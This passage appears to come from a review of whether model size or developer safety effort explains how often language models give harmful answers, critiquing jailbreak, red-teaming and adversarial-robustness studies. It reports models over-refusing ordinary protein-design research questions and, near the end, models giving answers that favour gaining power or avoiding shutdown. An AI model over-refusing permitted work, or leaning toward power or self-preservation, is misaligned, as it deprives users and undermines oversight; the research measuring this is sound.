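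Failure-First also acknowledges that it tested different providers with partly different sets of prompts. If one company's models got harder prompts, the difference in difficulty would look like a difference between companies. Failure-First argues that prompts alone are unlikely to explain such a large effect, but that argument is much weaker once the 55 per cent due to chance is subtracted.

Failure-First's later post, *Frontier Model Safety*, gives a correlation of −0.140 between parameter count and attack success rate across 24 models. Parameter count therefore explains about 2 per cent of the variance, nearly double the earlier 1.1 per cent. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the later one covers more models. But the post repeats the ratio of 57.5 without recalculating it. If the provider's share had stayed at 65.3 per cent, adding three models would have cut the ratio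 to about 33, which suggests it is too unstable to be useful.

Neither analysis shows that size is irrelevant. With 24 models, a correlation of −0.140 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.51 to 0.28, which includes the Delft figure of −0.27. In the earlier analysis, the attack success rate fell by 0.6 points for each doubling in size, or about 2 points for a tenfold increase. The reported p-value implies an interval of very roughly −11 to 7 points for that increase. Failure-First estimates that it would need 60 or more models to detect an effect of two or three points per doubling.

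The reported sizes are also inconsistent. The later post lists Nvidia's Nemotron Super with 230 billion parameters in one place and 120 billion in another. If such errors are random, they shrink the estimated slope for size towards zero, and a developer term can then capture some of the effect of size.

In Failure-First's table of six very large models, the smallest, Nemotron Super, had the highest attack success rate at 75 per cent, and the largest, Kimi K2.5 with 1.1 trillion parameters, had the lowest at 14 per cent. The post presents this as evidence against the idea that bigger models are safer, but these two results fit that idea. The four models in between follow no clear order. The post also describes DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, which are nearly equal in size, as a near-perfect controlled comparison. Their success rates on a stricter measure were 41 and 50 per cent, based on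 17 and 10 results. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

Other analyses show how easily the choice of categories can bias a comparison between size and developer. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) examined whether 16 models admit to being an AI when playing the role of a professional, which is related to honesty rather than harmlessness. Model identity improved the adjusted fit by 0.380, while parameter count improved it by 0.012. But each model has only one size, so model identity already includes the information in parameter count and had to fit at least as well before the adjustment. A more informative result is that models with 10 to 30 billion parameters differed by as much as 57 percentage points.

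In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025), language models tried to draw harmful output from one another. The ratio between the two models' sizes accounted for 5.5 per cent of the variation in harm, the target's family (its developer's model line) for 3.0 per cent, and the attacker's family for 8.6 per cent. Because the size ratio also depends on the attacker, it does not cleanly measure the effect of the target's own size.

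*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a developer effect. It gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, so differences in prompts cannot explain the result. The odds of a refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. The 95 per cent interval ran from 14.6 to 30.3 when the calculation treated answers to the same prompt as related, and from 5.7 to 77.6 when it treated answers from the same model as related. The second interval, whose lower end is still a big difference, is more suitable for a claim about developers because only four of the models were Anthropic's, and collecting thousands of answers from them does not add to the number of models.

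The prompts were mostly ordinary research questions, so many of these refusals are over-refusals. The analysis also did not adjust for size. Of Anthropic's strict refusals, 99.8 per cent carried the same policy code, from which Weidener and colleagues infer that the refusals come from the service through which people reach the models rather than from the models' parameters. A developer term in a regression would not separate the effect of filtering by the service from the effect of better training.

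### Release date and capability

Release date confounds any comparison of models from different years, but it is easy to include as a variable. Among all 72 models in Nakao and Takemoto's study, the rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61. Among the open models, violation rate had a correlation of −0.46 with release date and −0.36 with size.

However, when later models are also larger, adding release date to the regression makes the estimates less precise. Size and date then carry much of the same information, so their effects are hard to separate. The intervals for both get wider, and a few unusual models can change which one appears to matter more.

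It is also unclear what release date stands for. Part of its effect is progress that all developers share, such as published training methods, but another part may be growing effort by particular developers. If a company triples its safety team between two generations of models, the date term will capture some of the effect. Adjusting for date therefore makes the estimate for size more trustworthy but can make the estimated developer effect too small.

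Adjusting for capability as well, to compare equally able models fairly, has two problems. First, capability is partly a result of size. If larger models are more harmless because they understand requests better, then capability is a mediator, and holding it constant removes part of the effect of size.

The second problem is that a small model needs some other advantage to be as capable as a large one. If a model with 8 billion parameters gets the same exam score as one with 70 billion, it must have had something like better training data, a stronger teacher model or a later release date. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage can be large, with some developers up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. If developers who are good at training are also good at safety training, comparing models at equal capability means comparing small models from skilled developers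 with large models from less skilled ones. The adjustment would then introduce a new bias by making small models look safer than they are.

Adjusting for capability also partly adjusts for release date. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) extracted the main dimension along which models' benchmark scores vary and found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in it. Capability, release date and size largely rise together, so in a regression that includes all three, the coefficient for each will depend on the presence of the other two.

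A sensible approach is to fit the equation with and without capability. If the coefficient for size disappears when capability is added, regression can't show whether size works through capability or never had an effect of its own.

### Noise from judges and benchmarks

Even a well-designed regression gives unreliable results if the harmlessness scores are unreliable. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and the choice of judge can change the scores a great deal. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), replacing one judge with another raised the share of Google's Gemini answers rated unsafe from 6.4 to 17.4 per cent, even though the answers were the same. The two judges agreed on whether an answer was a refusal in 97.9 per cent of cases, so most of their disagreement was about whether answers that were not refusals were harmful.

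*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the uncertainty in an average safety score by source. Messing had three judges rate 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a widely used safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the uncertainty, and judges disagreeing about particular answers accounted for a further 16.7 per cent. The wording of the judges' instructions hardly mattered. In his applications, which also included a test of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small, so a correct margin of error would have been two to three times as wide.

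A judge that is equally strict with every model has little effect on a comparison between them, because it raises all the rates together. Changing the judge in the Gemini study nearly tripled the overall rate but only moved the main difference between test conditions from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared models of three sizes, each in a normal version and a version without refusals. The model under test accounted for more of the variation in scores than the judge did, even among models that differed only in size.

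Errors that vary by developer are more serious because they bias the estimated developer effect, and testing more prompts will not remove them. A judge model may also favour models from its own company. Weidener and colleagues guarded against this by never having a model judge another from the same company. One of their three main judges came from Nvidia, so when they added an Nvidia model to the test, a separate panel without an Nvidia judge assessed its answers.

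Benchmarks also add noise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and the tendency to agree with users. These tests don't cover harmful requests, but they have similar measurement problems. The benchmark a question came from explained 15.1 per cent of the variation in results. Asking the same questions in open-ended rather than multiple-choice form moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. The estimated reliability of a single combined safety score for distinguishing the models was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be anything from worthless to very good. A regression with such a score as its outcome might miss an effect of size or developer because the score is too noisy.

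Estimating a developer's effect requires comparing models of similar size from different companies. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Mistral and the Chinese company 01.AI, on five benchmarks. They varied only settings that evaluators routinely choose, such as the wording of the instructions, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. On every benchmark, some change of settings reversed the ranking of two models. On XSTest, a test of over-refusal, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared. The model mattered more than the settings on only one of the four benchmarks where Li and colleagues could compare the two. A researcher who ran XSTest with only one set of settings could have reported a developer effect in either direction between any two of these companies.

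## Comparisons of large and small models from the same developer

Developers often release an open model in several sizes at about the same time. These models usually share a design, much of their training text and a policy on what to refuse, so comparing them avoids most of the differences between companies that confuse comparisons across the whole market. Open models suit this comparison because their sizes are public and researchers can run them without the filters that online services add.

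HarmBench, the 2024 benchmark whose requests Ren and colleagues also used, provided an early comparison within model families, covering sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, reports that HarmBench's makers saw no link between size and resistance to attack within a family, and that they thought training data and procedure mattered more. That result favours the effort explanation, but it doesn't cover models below 7 billion parameters. Newer studies include much smaller models and have found trends in both directions.

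### What an overall score hides

*aiXamine* covers 121 models and uses 46 tests in nine areas. It scores each area from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the nine. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only to 76.3 at 27 billion. *aiXamine* concludes that a model needs roughly 4 billion parameters to learn complex safety behaviour and that further growth adds little.

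Most of the nine areas, including hallucination, secure code, bias and privacy, are unrelated to harmful requests. Between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5's hallucination score rose from 32.0 to 68.8, which accounts for more than a quarter of the overall gain. Its privacy score fell from 65.9 to 51.0. The table gives the scores for the three areas closest to harmlessness, in order of model size.

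| Family (billions of parameters) | Safety alignment | Resistance to attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (0.8, 2, 4, 9, 27) | 94.8, 96.3, 85.2, 86.6, 85.6 | 54.5, 62.8, 98.6, 98.8, 99.5 | 69.0, 72.9, 78.5, 78.7, 79.6 |
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12, 27) | 93.8, 93.2, 92.8, 92.7 | 53.5, 49.2, 49.7, 48.0 | 84.3, 90.0, 93.1, 94.6 |
| Gemma 4 (about 2, about 4, 26, 31) | 97.7, 98.1, 97.3, 97.4 | 45.6, 52.9, 72.7, 73.6 | 69.7, 72.3, 82.3, 85.3 |
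| Llama 3 (1, 3, 8, 70) | 97.0, 94.3, 96.6, 94.1 | 67.6, 58.3, 55.4, 47.8 | 81.9, 93.8, 90.3, 94.0 |

Safety alignment mainly measures whether a model declines harmful requests. Outside Qwen3.5, it barely changes with size, partly because even the smallest models score above 93 and have little room to improve. Resistance to attack rises with size in two families, by 45 points in Qwen3.5 and 28 in Gemma 4, but falls in the other two, by about 5 in Gemma 3 and 20 in Llama 3. Size alone can't explain why it rises in some families and falls in others. Only the last column changes in the same direction in all four families, with the largest model answering more harmless requests than the smallest.

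The 4-billion-parameter threshold doesn't hold for every model family either. The overall score of Google's Gemma 3 rose 4.3 points between 1 and 4 billion parameters and another 5.1 between 4 and 27 billion. Gemma 4, which the analysis of size excludes, rose 3.0 points between its smallest and second-smallest models and 7.5 between its second- and third-smallest.

Qwen3.5's safety alignment score drops from 96.3 at 2 billion parameters to 85.2 at 4 billion, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with refusals. The score is an average of nine tests. Seven of them mostly check whether a model complies with harmful requests, and the 4-billion model averages 99.5 on these. The other two use moderation software to look for toxic or otherwise harmful language, and it scores 41.0 and 29.5 on them. The 2-billion model could have averaged at most 100 on the first seven, so nearly all of the drop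 must come from the other two.

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) argue in *SSP-Bench* that averaging the nine tests mixes two properties. Their research group also made *aiXamine*, so this is partly a criticism of the group's own earlier method. They wrote new harmful prompts and compared the resulting ranking of models with the old rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.67 for the ranking from the seven refusal tests and −0.02 for the ranking from all nine.

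They attribute the low moderation scores to refusals, which give the software little text to assess. That seems incomplete, because a short refusal contains nothing toxic. Another possibility is that the software reacts to Qwen3.5's written reasoning, which may repeat an offensive request before declining it. Deniz and colleagues did find private details in Qwen3.5's visible reasoning that the final answer withheld.

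### Families in which larger models do worse

Deniz and colleagues found that larger Gemma 3 models generally gave more unsafe answers than smaller ones. They tested the models on 1,768 new prompts, which they built from documented AI incidents and existing collections of harmful requests so that models could not simply have memorised the right responses. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe. The share of unsafe answers was 6.2 per cent at 1 billion parameters, 8.6 at 4 billion, 15.6 at 12 billion and 14.5 at 27 billion. On the older tests, the smallest and largest models were only 1.1 points apart.

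When the researchers read individual answers, they found cases where the largest model gave an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full, while the smallest model refused outright. The researchers do not report how common these cases were, so the pattern is a plausible but unmeasured explanation of the trend.

The percentages for Gemma 3 imply that its models answered a different set of prompts from the other families, for instance 118 about cyberattacks instead of 151. This makes comparisons with other families unreliable, though it does not affect the comparison of sizes within Gemma 3. More seriously, a table that compares two judges puts the 27-billion-parameter model at 13.5 per cent safe, while the main results put it at 85.5 per cent with the same judge. No other model's two figures differ by more than 26 points. The steepness of the trend is therefore uncertain,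 though its direction may well be right.

The trend also has exceptions on these prompts. Qwen3.5's unsafe rate was 1.4 per cent at 4 billion parameters, 0.9 per cent at 27 billion and 1.1 per cent at 122 billion. The rate for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models fell with size, from 2.9 per cent at 20 billion parameters to 0.6 per cent at 120 billion.

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five collections of harmful requests. They found no consistent relationship between size and safety, but concluded that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most open families.

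That conclusion rests on fewer model families than it seems to, because the direction of the trend is reported for only five. Safety worsened with size in GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and a group of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and improved in Gemma. The Gemma trend is based on two models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. If size made no difference and each family were equally likely to go either way, safety would worsen with size in at least four of the five families 19 per cent of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that larger models are not always safer, but weak evidence that size makes models less safe.

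Li and colleagues ranked GPT-OSS-20B as the safest model and GPT-OSS-120B as the third safest. The three safest families were GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3, and the three most vulnerable were Seed-OSS, the DeepSeek-R1 distillations and an older Mistral generation. For each of five collections of requests, the researchers took the highest attack success rate that a model reached under any of their settings, and they ranked the models by the average of these five rates.

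A worst-case score makes sense for a developer who expects attackers to try everything and share what works. It is less informative about ordinary use, because a model that resists nearly every attack but fails badly under one will rank low. The method also treats models somewhat unevenly, because those that can answer with or without written reasoning faced the attacks in both modes and so had more chances to reach a high maximum. This affects the ranking of model families more than the comparison of sizes within a family.

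Whether a larger model is less safe can also depend on whether it writes out its reasoning, a setting the user can change. Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contains harmful content. On one collection, when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, the attack success rate rose from 15.6 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 21.9 per cent at 32 billion. When the same two models answered directly, it fell from 8.8 to 7.0 per cent.

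The order of the two GPT-OSS models is also uncertain. The 120-billion-parameter model ranks below the smaller one here, but *aiXamine* gives it the better score for resistance to attack, 91.9 against 87.7.

The differences between families in this ranking are far larger than most of the differences between sizes. Li and colleagues suggest that the family differences reflect how much each developer invested in safety, though they did not measure investment. Release date is another likely cause. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model from December 2025 had an attack success rate about 40 per cent lower than that of its 7-billion-parameter model from September 2023. An analyst who treated these models as one family would mistake two years of progress for an effect of doubling the size.

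### Families in which larger models do better

Pal found a steep opposite trend in two families. He tested 12 models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, on 400 plain harmful requests and then on adversarial versions of the same requests. The table shows the six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. Confused replies neither clearly refuse an adversarial prompt nor clearly comply with it.

| Model | Plain requests answered | Attack success rate | Confused replies | Attack success rate minus confused replies |
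|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

The larger models' advantage was already present with plain requests, and adversarial prompts made it more visible. These prompts raised the rate at which models answered by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and by only 11 for the largest, but the smallest model also started from a higher rate. Pal therefore compared odds, meaning the chance that a model answers divided by the chance that it does not. Adversarial prompts multiplied the odds by between about 6 and 18 for all 12 models, with only a slight difference between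 small and large ones. That difference nearly vanished when he allowed for a judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe replies.

Pal also describes earlier work with similar findings. Zhang and colleagues tested 63 small models and found large differences between families, but within one family, a 1.6-billion-parameter model was about four times as easy to attack as a 12-billion-parameter one. Yi and colleagues found that most small models are weaker than large ones, and that size matters more under attack than with plain requests.

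The main weakness of Pal's comparison is that he ran the small and large models differently. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer ran on a free Google cloud computing service, in a compressed form that stores each parameter less precisely. Most of the larger models ran through an online service, either uncompressed or under unknown settings. In both families, the largest drop occurs where the method changes. Pal did not run any model both ways, which would have shown how much the difference in method matters.

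A second difficulty is that the judge sometimes counted a muddled reply as a successful attack because it contained harmful fragments, and small models gave many more muddled replies. To test the extreme case in which every muddled reply was counted as a success, Pal subtracted all of them from the attack success rate (last column). Small models still did much worse than large ones, so he concluded that the size effect holds.

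Within each group, the effect of size is less clear. After the subtraction, the Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters are less than a percentage point apart, although one is 14 times the size of the other and both ran on the same hardware. Their rates on plain requests were 11.8 and 8.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The differences that remain after the subtraction are mostly between the small compressed models and the large hosted ones. The subtraction is deliberately strict and probably removes some real successes, so size may still matter among the small models, but these data don't establish that it does.

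Two models outside the Llama and Qwen families break the size trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 25.4 per cent, less than half that of the slightly smaller Llama 3.2 model. Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters in total, reached 41.0 per cent. With confused replies removed, Pal's figures are 16.2 per cent for Phi and 36.4 per cent for the Llama model, although he writes that Phi's lead over models of similar size disappears. A 20-point gap at nearly equal size is hard to explain without differences in how the developers trained their models.

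### Safety through incapacity

A small model may attempt a harmful task and fail, so a size trend can reverse depending on whether evaluators count compliance or useful harmful answers. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, a small model attempts 60 and gives 30 useful answers, while a large model attempts 40 and gives 38 useful answers. An evaluator who counts compliance would conclude that the large model is safer, but one who counts useful answers would conclude the opposite.

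Incapacity probably helps explain why the two studies disagree about Llama. Subtracting *aiXamine*'s resistance scores from 100 gives attack success rates of about 32 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model and 52 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one. Pal's figures are 66 and 17 per cent. Both studies tested the same small model, but their large models were different releases of the same size.

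Some of *aiXamine*'s adversarial prompts disguise the request, so a weak model may not understand it, and its failure will count as resistance. Giskard found a similar disadvantage for larger models. In Pal's study, the judge could count a small model's muddled reply as a successful attack. Each effect would push the results in the direction its study found, but neither study shows how much of the gap it explains. Differences in how the models were run may also matter.

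The smallest Gemma 3 model seems to be harmless partly because it refuses requests and partly because it is less capable. Deniz and colleagues give one example in which it refuses and another in which it offers general advice without the harmful detail that the largest model provides. The second answer could come from caution or from lack of knowledge. In the same benchmark's test of factual questions, the 1-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers more than half of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model. A model that gets so many ordinary facts wrong is unlikely to give reliable instructions for anything dangerous.

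This kind of safety lasts only while the model remains weak. If the next generation of 1-billion-parameter models are more capable but refuse no more often, their harmful-response rate will rise. A buyer who chose a small model for its low rate would then get more harmful responses after upgrading.

The difference between plain and adversarial requests explains less of the disagreement than expected. If larger models were better both at recognising harmful intent and at following adversarial prompts, they would do better on plain requests and worse under attack. In Pal's two families, the larger models did better on both. Llama 3 in *aiXamine* is closer to the prediction because the 70-billion-parameter model is much worse under attack, but it is also slightly worse on safety alignment. The Gemma 3 result falls between the plain and adversarial cases because many of the new prompts add misleading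 context to a harmful request.

### Cautious small models

Over-refusal can also make a small model look safer. In *aiXamine*, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answered 84.3 per cent of harmless requests, while the 27-billion-parameter model answered 94.6 per cent.

The two sets of tests give different results on how much the small model's extra caution matters. In *SSP-Bench*, the smallest Gemma 3 model answered 96.3 per cent of harmless requests and the largest 99.7 per cent, but the largest also gave unsafe answers more often, by 8 points. Multiplying the safe share by the answered share, as *SAGE* does, gives the small model 90 per cent and the large one 85. The same calculation with *aiXamine*'s scores gives the small model 79 per cent and the large one 88, so which model is better depends on the prompts the evaluator chose.

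Caution may also explain part of the most impressive size effect in *aiXamine*, Qwen3.5's rise to near-perfect resistance. The Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion or more parameters answered only 37 to 43 per cent of the requests in OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that sound dangerous. But caution can't explain all of the rise, because the larger Qwen3.5 models answered more harmless requests overall than the two smallest.

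### Whether siblings get the same safety training

All these comparisons assume that a developer gives its small and large models the same safety training. *aiXamine* states that the Qwen, Gemma 3 and Llama models it compares share the same post-training within each family. If this assumption is wrong, safety effort varies with model size even within one company, and the comparisons cannot separate the effects of the two.

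Qwen3.5's scores give some reason for doubt. Between 2 and 4 billion parameters, resistance to attack jumps from 62.8 to 98.6 and the hallucination score from 37.9 to 68.8. Resistance then changes by less than one point up to 122 billion parameters. The scores don't show whether this sudden improvement in several areas occurred because models need a minimum size to learn them, because Alibaba trained its two smallest models differently, or because those two models ran with different default settings.

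The Llama models in *aiXamine* come from three releases: the two smallest from 3.2, the 8-billion-parameter model from 3.1 and the largest from 3.3. Pal also mixed two of these releases. Any change that Meta made to its safety training between releases will look like an effect of size.

The DeepSeek-R1 distillations are a clearer case, because they differ in their original developer and in how much safety training they had received, as well as in size. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its much larger R1 model, and Li and colleagues report that only some of those starting models had already been through post-training. These differences matter because some of the evidence that larger models are easier to attack comes from this group. Li and colleagues found that trend in four families, including this one, and Pal cites earlier work in which the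 success rate of one attack on the distillations rose from about 33 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 55 per cent at 32 billion.

When a developer distills a small model from its own large one, the small model may learn the large one's refusals, which can hide an advantage of size. But distillation that focuses on other skills can weaken refusals, as *aiXamine* and Li and colleagues both found for some distilled models. The small model then looks worse for a reason that has little to do with its parameter count.

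Some developers may put less effort into safety for a 1-billion-parameter model because such a model can do little damage, but others may not.

Developers could settle much of this question by publishing the post-training data, teacher models and safety tests they used for each size. Otherwise, researchers who want a family of models that differ only in size have to train it themselves.

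## Experiments that change model size and keep the training recipe fixed

When researchers train the models themselves, they choose each model's size, so size can't depend on which company made the model or how much that company spends on safety. They can also give every size the same text, safety examples and test, which rules out extra safeguards that a developer might add because a model is powerful. These experiments therefore come much closer to measuring the direct effect of size than a survey of released models can.

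A fixed recipe can keep either the amount of training text or the amount of compute constant across model sizes. The Pythia models, a family of open research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, so the largest used several hundred times as much training compute as the smallest. Equal compute would have meant giving the large models far less text. Experiments with Pythia therefore measure the combined effect of more parameters and the extra compute they need.

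### Early experiments with human testers

The best-known early experiment comes from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, built models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and made four versions of each:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to make it behave like an assistant
- a prompted model, with 14 sample conversations in which the assistant is helpful, honest and harmless
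- a rejection-sampling model, which writes 16 answers and shows only the two that a separate scoring model rates least harmful
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to earn high ratings from that scoring model

The team paid 324 people in the United States to talk to the models and try to provoke harmful answers. The software assigned models at random, and the testers didn't know which one they had. They made 38,961 attempts. Most combinations of model size and version received between 1,151 and 3,081, but the prompted 52-billion-parameter model received 17,739 because the team used those conversations to train the scoring model.

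Ganguli and colleagues had testers rate their own success from 0 to 4 and used the scoring model to rate every answer for harmlessness, taking the worst answer's score as the result for each conversation. By the harmlessness score, larger models trained with human feedback were harder to provoke into harmful answers, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. The testers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

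The size trend therefore appears only on the score that those models were trained to maximise. A larger model may be better at earning a high score without being safer to the same degree. But the testers' ratings were noisy enough to hide a real trend. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement among them and the original tester was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

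The recipe also changed with size in one respect, because Ganguli and colleagues trained each model against a scoring model of the same size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studied the same method at Anthropic with seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger scoring models predicted people's preferences more accurately and were harder to exploit. Models trained against small scoring models eventually did badly when scored by the 52-billion-parameter scoring model. Part of the size trend may therefore come from better scoring models, which a developer could also use to train a small model.

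The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to provoke into harmful responses at every size. At 52 billion parameters, the model trained with human feedback only equalled the rejection sampling model on the harmlessness score. Rejection sampling worked about equally well at all three sizes, so the smallest model with it must have scored roughly as well as the largest model trained with human feedback. A method can therefore make up for a twentyfold difference in size, although this one often did so by making the model evasive and so less helpful to users.

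Bai and colleagues' experiments also show that one recipe can suit some model sizes better than others. Almost all their preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write differently, so the scoring models had to rate answers unlike those they were trained on, and training was less stable. Models less than one-fiftieth the size of the largest still improved, but the small models got worse at ordinary language tasks after training, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better at tasks given without worked examples. A difference in harmlessness between these models would partly reflect how well the data fitted each size.

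Bai and colleagues thought refusing was fairly easy to learn, since a model can earn a good harmlessness score by recognising harmful requests and declining them. Being helpful at the same time is harder. Larger scoring models were better at judging helpfulness and harmlessness together, and they depended less on the exact mix of the two in the training data. If the same is true of the assistants, size may matter more for avoiding excessive refusals than for learning to refuse.

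### Robustness before and after safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested many more model sizes than Ganguli and colleagues did. They fine-tuned ten Pythia models and the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as binary classifiers, using 20,000 examples and the same settings for each.

The six tasks were spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, two tasks based on people's judgements of helpful and harmless answers, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. Qwen2.5 did only the first four. Howe and colleagues then ran automated attacks on the classifiers. The attack success rate is the share of examples that a classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Excluding examples that the classifier already got wrong helps separate poor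 classification from poor resistance to attack, which is much harder to do with open-ended answers.

Before any safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100 per cent for the smallest Pythia model to under 20 per cent for the largest. On spam, the rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and on word length it hardly depended on size. Qwen2.5's larger models did better on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. If size alone protected a model, the direction of its effect shouldn't depend on the task.

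Howe and colleagues then gave the classifiers adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples with the correct labels. Each round added 200 new attacked examples and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some ordinary. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds cut it to below 5 per cent for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall.

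Larger models also resisted modified versions of the attack better, although no model size reliably resisted a version that differed more from the attacks used in training. But training on a weak attack helped small models somewhat against a stronger one, while it helped large models little.

A classifier has one right answer for each example, whereas an assistant can refuse, partly comply or give a harmless alternative. Howe and colleagues therefore also tested Alibaba's finished Qwen2.5 assistants on harmful requests. Larger assistants were consistently harder to attack. Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from the safety training Alibaba had already given them. That fits the classifier results, but the researchers didn't do that training themselves, and Alibaba may have trained the sizes differently.

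### How size can raise the return on safety effort

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. In this invented example, size makes no difference until the developer adds safety training:

| Harmful-response rate | No safety training | Same safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 30% |
| Large model | 60% | 10% |

With *T* equal to 1 for models that had safety training and *L* equal to 1 for large models, and both otherwise 0, the equation is:

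rate = 60 − 30*T* − 20(*T* × *L*)

The trained large model gives harmful answers 50 percentage points less often than the untrained small one. Training alone accounts for 30 of those points and size alone for none. The other 20 appear only when a model is both large and trained, so they can't be credited to either cause alone. The size and effort explanations can both be correct here, because the same training reduces harmful answers more in the larger model.

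Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that simple measures for making a model helpful, honest and harmless brought larger benefits in larger models. Ganguli and colleagues later used one of these measures, a set of sample conversations, with live testers and found that it made no significant difference. So a benefit that grows with model size on a fixed list of questions may disappear when people try to provoke the model.

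An interaction between model size and safety training could also explain why Ren and colleagues found different trends among base models and chat models. If so, a survey of models on the market would show an effect of size mainly among those from developers who do safety training.

Howe and colleagues' large models needed fewer training examples than their small models to reach the same level, but more compute, so whether larger models give a better return depends on how one measures effort. For a developer whose main expense is paying people to write and check examples, a large model is the better investment. A developer with plenty of examples but few chips would reach the same level with less compute by using a small model.

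A large model may also need fewer examples because it starts closer to the desired behavior. Howe and colleagues found that large models that were more robust before training stayed ahead during it, but the gap didn't widen. This effect is weaker than the interaction in the table, where training creates the gap. Ganguli and colleagues' results are closer to the table, since their plain models showed no size trend and their models trained with human feedback showed one, though only on the harmlessness score.

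### Measuring the cost of correction

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tried to put a number on how the cost of safety training changes with size. He preregistered both of his main studies, meaning that he published the analysis plan before looking at the results, which makes it harder to choose a method because it gives a striking answer. His formula for the cost is:

*B* = *aN*<sup>α</sup>

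Here *B* is the compute needed to bring a particular failure below a fixed rate, *N* is the number of parameters, and *a* is a constant. The exponent α describes how quickly *B* rises with *N*. Training on one example takes compute roughly in proportion to *N*, so an exponent of 1 means that models of every size need the same number of examples, and an exponent below 1 means that larger models need fewer.

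One study reanalysed Howe and colleagues' data for eight Pythia classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Its target was an attack success rate of at most 10 per cent on the spam task, with a loss of no more than two points of ordinary accuracy. In the other study, Canale trained an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, for each of seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He left the released parameters unchanged and used the same training settings at every size.

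The Qwen2.5 study covered false answers, sycophancy and "risky dispositions", meaning answers that favour gaining power or wealth, or avoiding shutdown. None of these involves a harmful request from a user. Canale explored attacks on refusals during development but dropped them before registering the study's plan.

| What the training corrected | Exponent α (95% interval) | Examples a model ten times larger needs |
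|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Pythia spam classifiers | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 38% as many |
| Risky dispositions, Qwen2.5 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | 30% as many |
| False answers, Qwen2.5 | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | 9% as many |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) | 68% as many, but possibly no fewer |

The last column follows from the fitted exponents. The sycophancy figure includes two training runs that Canale added at 72 billion parameters after a single run at that size gave an odd result.

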